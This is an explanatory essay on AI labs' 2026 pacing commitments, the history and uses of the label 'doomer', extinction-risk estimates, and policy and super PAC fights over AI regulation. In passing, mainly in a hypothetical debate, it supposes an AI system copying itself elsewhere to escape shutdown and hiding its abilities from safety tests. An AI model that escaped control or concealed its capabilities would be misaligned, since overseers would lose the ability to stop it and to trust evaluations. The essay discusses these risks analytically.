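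Altman replied that OpenAI would match the evaluators, a quick and clear example of the race to the top. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, says he had told staff the day before Amodei's essay appeared that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he said the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American companies. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, notes that Altman also made clear that pacing didn't mean stopping. Musk replied, "Dario is right", without committing xAI to anything.

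Critics then noticed that Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the essay. The release didn't break any promise, since Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting training or progress, and Anthropic must have trained most of the model before he published. But each release brings in money for the next model and pushes rivals to respond. For six weeks, there was no sign that the essay had changed Anthropic's schedule.

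### Six weeks in November

On 26 October Anthropic told prospective investors in a prospectus that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from data. In November Amodei said that Anthropic had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" and says that no incident prompted it.

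Anthropic also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. It had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had offered in June to slow down only if every rival did the same. The November delay had no such condition, so it is better evidence of sincerity.

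Anthropic's pretraining delay did much less to slow AI than the headlines implied. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model by the AI Futures Project to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI was speeding up its own development, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

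Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei compares the delay with Anthropic's lead, while Lifland estimates when danger arrives. A six-week delay could be a real sacrifice for a company and still give everyone else only two extra days before the danger arrives. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, and that this would probably require an agreement with China.

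Part of the delay also served Anthropic's business interests. Amodei says it was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Those weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property, and even a company with no fear of extinction would want to stop China or a competitor from stealing them.

Outsiders have no independent record of the original schedule. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The prospectus is the best answer to this doubt, because a false statement in it could expose the company to legal penalties. Even Tech Trenches, which finds the pause unimpressive, believes for this reason that Anthropic moved something in its schedule. In the prospectus, Anthropic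 also warned investors before they bought shares that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

The flotation raised $81.3 billion, the most any flotation has ever raised, and Amodei's essay followed 11 days later. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings keep coming close to product launches and financing events, but admits that it can't prove anyone timed them. The pattern is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic released models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus between the two and listed soon after. Almost any day that autumn was close to a launch or a financing event.

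Its share price doesn't settle the matter either. Tech Trenches reported the shares up about 7 per cent on the morning of the essay, and UA.News reported them up 16 per cent on the day. But MSCI was adding the company to its indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy, and a broker had just recommended the shares. Investors at least didn't treat the delay as a disaster. OpenAI had put off its own listing by September, though that may have had nothing to do with either company's warnings.

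OpenAI's essay of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, required no immediate sacrifice from the company. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, while calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". A lab would have to demonstrate adequate protections before moving to the next level of capability, but they set no numerical limit, timetable or penalty. They say OpenAI would rather not build superintelligence than lose control of it, and ask every frontier lab to make the same commitment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

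At the start of December, Anthropic's delay still had weeks left. Amodei has said the company will extend it if security isn't good enough by January. An extension would be harder to explain as a convenient gap in the schedule, and Anthropic would now have to justify it to shareholders. UA.News cites a Yahoo Finance estimate that the effects of a longer pause might appear in the second half of 2027.

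## Where the word "doomer" came from and whom it covers

The word "doomer" was at least twenty years old when OpenAI's lawyers called Stuart Russell a "prominent AI doomer" in 2026. It first referred to people who expected civilisation to collapse for lack of oil.

### From oil to a cartoon

In the mid-2000s, internet forums on *peak oil* discussed what would happen once world oil production began to fall. In Peak Oil Debunked's *307. CONFESSIONS OF AN EX-DOOMER* (2006), a writer who signed himself Doctor Doom wrote that he read the website Life After the Oil Crash, went into "a black despair" and became a doomer. He soon met fatalists, who thought there was nothing to do but wait for the end, and "powerdowners", who wanted to wind industrial society down and seemed to look forward to farming. He found the two groups hard to tell apart because both thought the end of modern life was inevitable.

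Some people accepted the name. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself a doomer, told readers of his website to eat lower on the food chain and adapt their homes. Others used it to make fun of them. *Meet The Doomers* (Bull, 2009) quotes a Toronto Star article about two survivalists, which called the writers James Howard Kunstler and Matt Savinar "high priests of the doomer set".

Doctor Doom gave up doomerism because he found four mistakes in the argument. One was that doomers rejected each alternative to oil because it couldn't replace oil alone, without asking whether several could do it together. But he also called doomerism a dogma and accused the powerdowners of hoping to lead the new society themselves. Toby Hemenway, who wrote about sustainable farming, relied more on explaining why people believed in an oil collapse, which he traced to the Christian story of the apocalypse.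 He may have been right about why the idea appealed to people, but its appeal has no bearing on how much oil is in the ground.

World oil production kept rising, so the word already had a failed prediction attached to it when people began using it about AI.

The word had also come to describe a type of young man. According to Know Your Meme, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a cartoon of "The 23 Year Old DOOMER" on 16 September 2018. He drinks, hasn't made a friend since 2012, and "cares... but knows there's nothing he can do". Later versions often gave him a black beanie and a cigarette. What he expected to go wrong hardly mattered, whereas an oil doomer was somebody who believed a particular forecast.

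The word reached a wider public through the climate debate. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker that it was too late to prevent a climate catastrophe, and commentators discussed him as a doomer. Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, had made a similar case in a paper that had more than half a million downloads by March 2020. The climate scientist Michael Mann called Bendell's outlook "crypto-denialism", because it would lead to the same inaction as denying climate change.

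Mann wanted governments to do more about the climate, and he thought doomers were discouraging them. In AI, most people who use the word complain that doomers want governments to do too much. Anyone who knows the word from the climate debate will expect an AI doomer to have given up, which is rarely true.

### "Decel", e/acc and the OpenAI board

Long before people used the word "doomer", they dismissed fears of AI with words like "alarmist" and "hysterical", which described the speaker instead of the claim. In January 2016 a Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI, including Musk, who had helped to launch an AI lab the month before. Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical" that April, and in 2017 he said it was irresponsible to "drum up these doomsday scenarios".

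The "doom" in "doomer" came from the people who feared AI. They had written about p(doom) on LessWrong since at least 2009, though few outsiders knew the term until 2023. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote there that humanity was very unlikely to solve alignment and should aim to "die with dignity". He measured dignity by how much someone improved the odds of survival, so he was still telling readers to try, but the phrase sounded like giving up.

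The earliest known trace of effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a newsletter that four pseudonymous authors published the following month. The name is a play on *effective altruism*, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and whose members often worry about AI. Guillaume Verdon, one of e/acc's founders, is a physicist who once worked on quantum computing at Google. He posted as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him in December 2023.

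Verdon and his allies start from the claims that the universe tends towards greater entropy, or disorder, and that life speeds this up by consuming energy. They conclude that civilisation should use more and more energy, with AI as the main means of doing so. Even if the physics is right, it doesn't follow that people ought to speed up the increase in entropy. Most accelerationists also consider the risk of extinction negligible, and think that many competing AIs would be safer than government control.

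But some accelerationists seem to accept the risk. Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who studies people working on AI, explains in TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* that in the accelerationist view, building AI quickly is good "even if it does wipe out humanity", because intelligence would advance. Someone who thinks this may agree with Yudkowsky about what is likely to happen and disagree only about whether it would be bad.

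"Decel", short for "decelerationist", is the accelerationists' name for someone who wants to slow technology down. They often use it interchangeably with "doomer", although "doomer" describes what someone expects to happen rather than the policy they want. Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at a Santa Clara University centre, told TechTarget that "doomer" is "basically a group signifier", meaning that people who use it show which side they are on.

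By the summer of 2023, the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. On 17 November, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with them. Many people on social media and in the press explained his dismissal as a fight between doomers and accelerationists, and The Economist wrote of "doomers" and "boomers". This explanation was easy to believe because two of the directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism.

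The evidence that OpenAI's board removed Altman over safety is weak, though. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, wrote that the board hadn't acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Shear has put his p(doom) between 5 and 50 per cent and had argued for slowing AI down sharply, so he had little reason to play down a safety motive. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm it hired to investigate also found that concerns about safety and the pace of development had not led to the dismissal. But people went on using the two camps to explain the industry. In December the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned a defence conference against "effective acceleration".

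### What the people called doomers think

People called doomers hold at least three views of the danger: that extinction is plausible enough to act on, that it is likely, and that it is close to certain. The estimates below concern somewhat different events.

| View | Person | Stated chance | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible enough to act on | Dario Amodei | 25% (2025) | Slower progress and outside evaluators, but no pause |
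| Plausible enough to act on | Elon Musk | About 20% (2025) | Regulation, while he builds AI himself |
| Plausible enough to act on | Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% (2024) | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe |
| Plausible enough to act on | Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum | 12% (2025) | Faster work on defensive technologies |
| Likely | Daniel Kokotajlo | 70–80% (2025) | Disclosure of what labs' internal models can do |
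| Likely | Dan Hendrycks | Over 80% (2023) | States deterring each other from racing to superintelligence |
| Close to certain | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | An international ban |
| Close to certain | Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist | At least 99.9% | No superintelligence, ever |

Amodei and Musk both think extinction is plausible enough to act on. So do Altman and Hassabis, who have said only that the chance is above zero but signed the Statement on AI Risk. Many researchers share this view. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. If everyone with that view is a doomer, the word covers most of the people in the survey and conveys little about any of them.

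Some people who consider extinction likely have worked for the labs. Hendrycks has advised xAI on safety, and David Duvenaud, a Toronto professor who puts the chance at 85 per cent, once led a safety team at Anthropic.

A person's estimate of the risk is a poor guide to the policy they want. Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent is slightly below Amodei's 25, but Hinton wants a ban on superintelligence and Amodei is trying to build something close to it. Hinton is also hard to classify by his estimate, because he adjusts it to allow for the opinions of people who worry less. He says the chance is above 50 per cent on his own reading of the evidence.

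Someone can also think that extinction is close to certain and still believe it can be prevented. Yudkowsky's figure describes where he thinks the world is heading, but he and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because they think governments could still stop anyone from building it.

Real fatalism about AI seems to be rare, though sympathetic observers sometimes see it. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Wong (August 2025) found the people who warn about AI becoming more panicked and harder to dismiss. He quoted Soares as saying "We've run out of time" to put enough technical safeguards in place, and took this as a move towards "a sort of fatalism". But Soares had not given up on stopping AI. The next month, he and Yudkowsky published a book calling for an international agreement to halt the race.

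In October 2026, about two dozen people met for a picnic in a San Francisco park between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic to talk about slowing AI down. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes three of them. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company, saw safety as an engineering problem but supported international cooperation to slow the race. Matthew Khoriaty wanted heavy regulation and legal liability, and had turned down a job at Amazon for a safety fellowship at a third of the pay. Elliot Callender wanted advanced AI stopped completely, had protested outside OpenAI for more than a month, and was planning more protests at the US Capitol. Callender sounds the most like the doomer stereotype, and takes more risks crossing the road because he expects to have less time left. He is not a fatalist, though, because he plans to spend the rest of his life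 trying to "make it not kill everyone."

### One sentence, answered two ways

Suppose a researcher writes: "There is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, so labs should have to pass outside tests before they train much stronger models."

A critic could reply that 10 per cent is too high because people can switch off the data centres an AI needs. The researcher might answer that a capable system could copy itself elsewhere before anyone noticed. The critic could instead accept the figure but argue that the tests would miss a system that hid its abilities, or that the work would move to countries without tests. Either of them could be wrong, but a listener would learn something about AI.

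If the critic replies, "That's just doomerism," the researcher has no premise to dispute, and the conversation turns to what sort of person the researcher is. If people believe AI is dangerous because they are doomers, like the young man in the cartoon, nobody needs to examine their reasons. The label also makes it harder to change one's mind. A researcher can lower an estimate from 10 per cent to 5 without embarrassment, but a change that small doesn't stop someone from being a doomer.

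Listeners who associate "doomer" with Yudkowsky may also assume that the researcher is nearly certain of extinction. The critic can then win the argument by showing that extinction is not certain, though the researcher never said it was. Even a 1 per cent chance would mean an expected 80 million deaths among eight billion people, so the case for testing might survive.

The charge also suggests that the researcher has given up, even though half of the sentence proposes a rule.

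A critic could fairly use "doomerism" as shorthand for the argument that a new prediction of the end of the world should start with a low probability, because people have made many such predictions and have always been wrong. Doctor Doom made this argument about oil. The researcher can answer the argument once the critic spells it out, for instance by asking how many of the earlier predictions most specialists in the subject took seriously.

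### The argument over dropping the word

In 2023 a member of LessWrong argued that people should stop saying "doomer", because it turns a belief based on evidence into an identity and splits people into tribes. The writer had thought it meant someone with a p(doom) above about 80 per cent, but found that a few people at a party each understood it somewhat differently. The writer recommended spelling out the meaning instead, as in "people who think AI is worth worrying about". Longer phrases are a nuisance, but the writer thought this might be an advantage, since it would encourage people to discuss ideas instead of each other.

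Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that a movement spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme needs a name, and that its critics can't be expected to find one. The obvious choice, "AI safety", no longer works well because labs use it for everything from preventing extinction to stopping a chatbot from insulting customers. Yudkowsky had complained that it now meant fashionable, fundable topics. He preferred "AI notkilleveryoneism", which is clear but didn't catch on. The reader therefore chose "doomer", accepting that it was rude, because the alternative was inaccurate.

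That is a decent defence of the word, which is short and roughly understood by most people. Some people also use it without hostility. Another reader reported that people at Constellation, an office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, and at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds such research, often used it as a plain description of a group of views. The journalist Garrison Lovely begins a sympathetic article with "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer." He introduces the article in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Liron Shapira, who hosts a show called *Doom Debates*, billed his 2025 conversation with Buterin as "Vitalik vs. AI doomer".

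Kaplan, however, said he had never heard anyone in AI safety call themselves a doomer. He and the LessWrong readers may have met different people. They may also be describing different situations, because a name that is harmless among colleagues can be an insult from an opponent.

Nobody has found a good replacement:

- "AI pessimist", which the LessWrong post suggested, would also fit Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender. They are severe critics of today's AI who reject the talk of extinction.
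- "MIRI-style pessimist", after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Yudkowsky founded, is more exact but means nothing to outsiders.
- "AI prepper" suggests someone stocking a bunker.
- Rob Bensinger, who has worked at the same institute, proposed a scale in 2024. People below 2 per cent would be "AGI risk fractionalists", those from 2 to 20 "AGI-wary", those from 20 to 80 "AGI-alarmed", and those above 80 "AGI-grim".

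Bensinger's scale is the most useful of these because it separates Amodei from Yudkowsky, but it makes the numbers look firmer than they are. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 per cent spans both "wary" and "alarmed", and so do Hinton's two figures. Bensinger also suggested other terms for what people want done about AI.

One reader doubted that a new word would help, because social media rewards people for attacking the other side whatever they call it. This is probably true of people who want to insult someone, but it is less convincing about those who picked the word up without meaning harm, and the post mainly addressed them.

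The other side has its own complaint, which one reader imagined as "you started it by calling us AI Risk Deniers". When somebody asked whether anyone had really done that, the only example offered was a half-remembered meme that the person couldn't find again. "Denier" was evidently much less common than "doomer", at least in 2023, but it has similar faults. It suggests that someone rejects a settled finding, as with climate change, when researchers still disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI. It also lumps together a person who puts the risk at 1 per cent and one who puts it at zero. "Sceptic" would describe the same people without the accusation.

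### Founders who say they aren't doomers

Amodei said on a podcast in July 2025 that he got very angry when people called him a doomer. He thought his father's death had taught him the harm slow progress does. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he made avoiding "doomerism" his first rule for discussing the risks.

He used the word for the belief that disaster is inevitable and for a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI. By his account, some of the least sensible people attracted the most attention in 2023 and 2024, demanded extreme measures without enough evidence, and provoked a backlash. He spent most of the essay warning about catastrophes, including AI that escapes human control and AI that helps people make biological weapons.

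A person can think that AI might kill millions and still dislike how others talk about it, and Amodei did credit people who had thought soberly about the danger for years. He may also have been right about the backlash. A founder would have reason to avoid a divisive word whether he sincerely wanted safety laws or only wanted to sell people AI.

But he didn't name the people he considered least sensible, so readers had to guess whether he meant anonymous accounts on social media or those who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, among them Bengio and Russell. By September 2026 he was calling for a slowdown himself. He can say that the evidence had changed, but someone who asked for a slowdown three years earlier might reasonably have expected some credit for seeing the problem coming.

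Running a lab makes it easier to warn without sounding like a doomer. Nobody can plausibly accuse Amodei of hating technology while he is building it. A critic outside the labs who makes the same prediction lacks that defence, and when lab leaders condemn doomerism in general, the critic can look like one of the people they mean. OpenAI used "doomer" directly against one such critic, Russell.

Disowning the word hasn't stopped others from applying it to the founders. In July, Abrams (2026) used "doomerism" in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* to describe the language of AI executives, including Altman and Musk. Abrams worried that such language could encourage attacks like the one in April, when a man who believed AI would probably end the human race threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Tenbarge (2026) used the word in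 *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, an article on what she saw as a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic. Neither writer is an accelerationist, so using the word no longer reliably shows which side a person is on.

Its meaning widened further that autumn, during a backlash against AI safety. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reported that industry insiders were helping to spread the backlash. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* treats Coxon, Amodei and Altman as parts of one doomer project, though Coxon had publicly criticised both men's companies. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* distinguishes an ideological camp from a corporate one led by Amodei, and accepts that most doomers are sincere, but claims that both camps want the right people in charge of AI. It admits that the ideological camp would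 rather halt AI entirely, but claims that this camp concedes that if AI is inevitable, its friends in San Francisco should run it. That is the founders' own argument for building AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book against it.

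## How the label is used in policy fights

By autumn 2026, people were calling both Yudkowsky and Altman "doomers". A label that broad lets opponents of a modest bill treat it as though its sponsors wanted to shut the industry down.

### The campaign against SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. One of the bill's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the Statement on AI Risk. Some opponents called the bill's backers "doomers". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed them in similar terms, writing that rules like these rested on an illusion of existential risk pushed by "a handful of delusional think-tanks".

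Other opponents criticized the bill itself. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's main AI research team, said it regulated a technology instead of its uses, which was like blaming the maker of an electric motor for whatever people built with it. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li thought the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down would scare people away from open models, which anyone can copy and modify. Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener replied that this was false, because the only criminal penalty was for knowingly lying to the state.

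In August he removed that penalty anyway, relaxed the legal standard, and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting a model. He could amend the bill to address complaints about particular clauses like these, but no amendment could address the charge of being "delusional".

Critics also attacked Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, saying he stood to profit from the bill because he had co-founded a company that tests AI systems for safety. He gave up his shares in the company and invited the investors who opposed the bill to do the same with theirs. Critics of the lab leaders keep asking them to show their sincerity with this kind of financial sacrifice.

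Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but he agreed that California couldn't wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting. He complained that the bill covered only the most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Taken at face value, this was an argument for more regulation. He may have had other reasons, since he had said that month that he was worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers, and Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress had opposed the bill. He then asked Li and other academics to advise on what should replace it, and a year later he signed SB 53.

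### David Sacks and Jack Clark

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published a speech about how AI made him feel. *Anthropic co-founder warns that you should be afraid of AI*, in Tom's Guide, recounts his memory of seeing creatures in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes. He argued that with AI, people turn on the light and the creature is real. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) added that signs of situational awareness, a system's apparent grasp of its own circumstances, came from something nobody could fully explain or predict, which he called "inherently very scary".

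Clark wanted the public to press the labs for data about whatever worried people, but he didn't ask anyone to stop building AI. Ingram (2025) noted in *Should we be afraid of AI?* that Clark reached no firm conclusion about how close the danger was.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied the next day that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Clark called this "perplexing". A week later Amodei answered that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

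Sacks's claim that Anthropic was behind the state AI bills could be checked. State legislators introduced more than a thousand of them in 2025, on subjects from faked images to hiring, and Anthropic can't have been behind most of them. His other claim, that the fear was a tactic, was about Clark's state of mind, and an executive's own essay about being afraid is poor evidence either way.

By November Sacks was talking about a "doomer industrial complex". He cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he attributed the gap to "propaganda money" (Fortune, 2025). Fortune traced that money largely to effective altruists. Safety donors have spent a lot on persuasion, but Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which reports the same two figures, puts Canada at 40 per cent and the Netherlands at 36, and a campaign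 aimed at American politics is unlikely to explain Dutch opinion.

Sacks wanted the federal government to override state AI laws, with mixed results. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on such laws. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. SB 53 stayed in force, and New York enacted its own law, the RAISE Act, also in December. Sacks was still making the charge in April 2026. The Indian Express reports that he said on a podcast that Anthropic was very good at releasing products and "scaring people".

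### Leading the Future and its rivals

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, started in August 2025. A *super PAC* is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants one national set of AI rules instead of state laws. Fortune (2025) quoted the group's promise to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and reported that the group's position would mostly match Sacks's.

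HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that the network's main committee funds one affiliate for Democrats and another for Republicans, and that a related non-profit can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. The network said it raised $125 million in 2025, but the main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million. Pledges and money held by affiliates might explain the gap.

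Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm gave a combined $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, credit the couple with $50 million, primarily for Republican campaigns. That total matches their gift to Leading the Future plus $25 million to Trump's super PAC, which The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* describes.

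Brockman told Musk in 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He said he donated because a few politicians were backing AI although it was unpopular, and he wanted to support them, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. He has also written that being pro-AI doesn't mean being anti-regulation. OpenAI said the gifts were personal, but in September 2026 he told staff that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction. He said he had no plans to give more, although he and his wife had pledged another $25 million. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes his message to staff, which The New York Times obtained.

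Brockman's gift helped pay for attacks on a legislator who was targeted mainly because of a safety law, which is an odd use of money for someone who fears a careless AI race. But the gift doesn't prove that OpenAI's calls for regulation are insincere, since a person can want a national law and dislike having fifty state ones.

The main rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules and opposes overriding state laws. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, lead it. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action, and Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the network. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred its donations from being spent on elections. This condition matters less than it sounds, because the group can use the donations for other work and spend more of its other money on elections.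 In June, Altman said he wouldn't donate himself but sympathised with those who did. Birnbaum (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out donations in 2026 US elections, backs funding reform*, reports that he also said OpenAI had to be able to "fight back" if competitors were using money against it.

Leading the Future's first major target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary. An article on the site of Encode AI, a pro-regulation group, estimates that Public First spent about $12 million supporting him, while *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) estimates about $15 million. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks implies that Public First spent about $13 million.

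Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry group defeated Bores but didn't get an opponent of regulation into the seat. Encode AI's Nathan Calvin argued that money from the group's opponents had undermined its plan to intimidate legislators. That may be true for legislators who can count on $12 million from Public First, but it won't reassure those without such support. Bores's law is still due to take effect in January 2027.

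Leading the Future's public statements mostly concern innovation and China, but some use equivalents of the label, such as a January warning that lawmakers shouldn't be "distracted by demagoguery". According to a column on The Verge Today, a site that reposts news, the super PAC calls what Public First stands for "doomerism", but this is second-hand. Its opponents could be just as rude. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the super PAC the offspring of "an unholy matrimony between big tech and the darkest corners of the DC swamp".

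Both networks pulled back after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The table lists some of the better-documented contests, using figures from Stan, Miller and colleagues, and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

| Contest | What the AI groups spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
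| New York House seat, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1m against Alex Bores. Public First: roughly $12–15m for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Two committees linked to Leading the Future: $4.8m for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
| Montana, House | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint, Republican. Guardrails Alliance: over $1m against him | Flint lost |
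| North Carolina, House | Leading the Future: over $500,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, House | Leading the Future: over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, in the primaries | Moskowitz won |
| North Carolina House seat, Democratic primary | Public First: over $1.6m for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| California, House | Guardrails Alliance: over $1m against Jimmy Gomez, Democrat, and $300,000 for his opponent | Gomez lost |

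Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation super PAC, started in June 2026 to counter Leading the Future. Several Republicans supported by Public First also lost.

Overall win rates are a poor measure of these groups' influence. Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. In April, Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* counted Buckhout's primary among Leading the Future's successes, but she lost in November. By October, Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

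### The reaction to the calls for a slowdown

Amodei published his essay on slowing down on Saturday 12 September 2026, and Altman and Musk supported him. The next day, during a visit to Ireland, Trump blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm*. On Monday he phoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles and put the call on speakerphone. Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

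DoNews' *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (2026), a Chinese column, reports that Huang told Trump he was right and that the audience applauded. Martindale's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (2026) reports that Huang called the worries "made up". He has also said that companies should slow their own work if they think they are losing control of their systems. This is a significant concession, because Amodei and Altman had just said something close to that about their own systems.

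Vice President JD Vance asked why the largest AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and suggested the campaign might be a "Trojan horse" to protect them from competitors. This account comes from Dossier, which shares his suspicion. His question is fair. The companies might be frightened, or want to burden smaller rivals, or want a mild federal law to replace tougher state ones. A draft bill that Anthropic was circulating would have replaced tougher state laws with a mild federal one.

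Others attacked effective altruism. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, named it as the ideology behind the calls to slow down. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) describes a picture of Trump that an account linked to the department posted on 16 September, with the caption "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, called this thinking "Marxism-Leninism for the algorithmic age". He argued that some safety advocates let a hypothetical catastrophe outweigh any sacrifice in the present, then claim authority on the grounds that only they understand it. His argument applies to anyone who multiplies a small probability by eight billion lives, but not to a person who thinks the chance is 25 per cent.

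Mark Zuckerberg disagreed without insulting anyone, arguing that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe and that Meta hadn't demanded that rivals copy its own delay. Those incentives are real when a product might soon embarrass its maker, but they are weaker for a catastrophe because the company would bear only a small part of the loss.

Amodei had partly anticipated the complaint about China. In his essay, he asked governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify their compliance. He didn't persuade the White House to require a slowdown. But on 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the voluntary White House accord, in which the companies promised, among other things, to keep their AI tools from hacking systems "in unintended ways".

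### The objections without the insults

The objection about China is the strongest of those made that month, but its strength depends heavily on the length of the slowdown. Trump has said that the United States leads China by about a year. If so, delaying every American lab by six weeks would use up about an eighth of the lead, and a two-year halt that China ignored would leave the United States a year behind. Dossier's phrase "unilateral disarmament" fits the long halt much better than the short delay. But even short delays would erode the lead if labs repeated them with each new model, so Amodei's supporters need either a limit on the total delay or an agreement with China.

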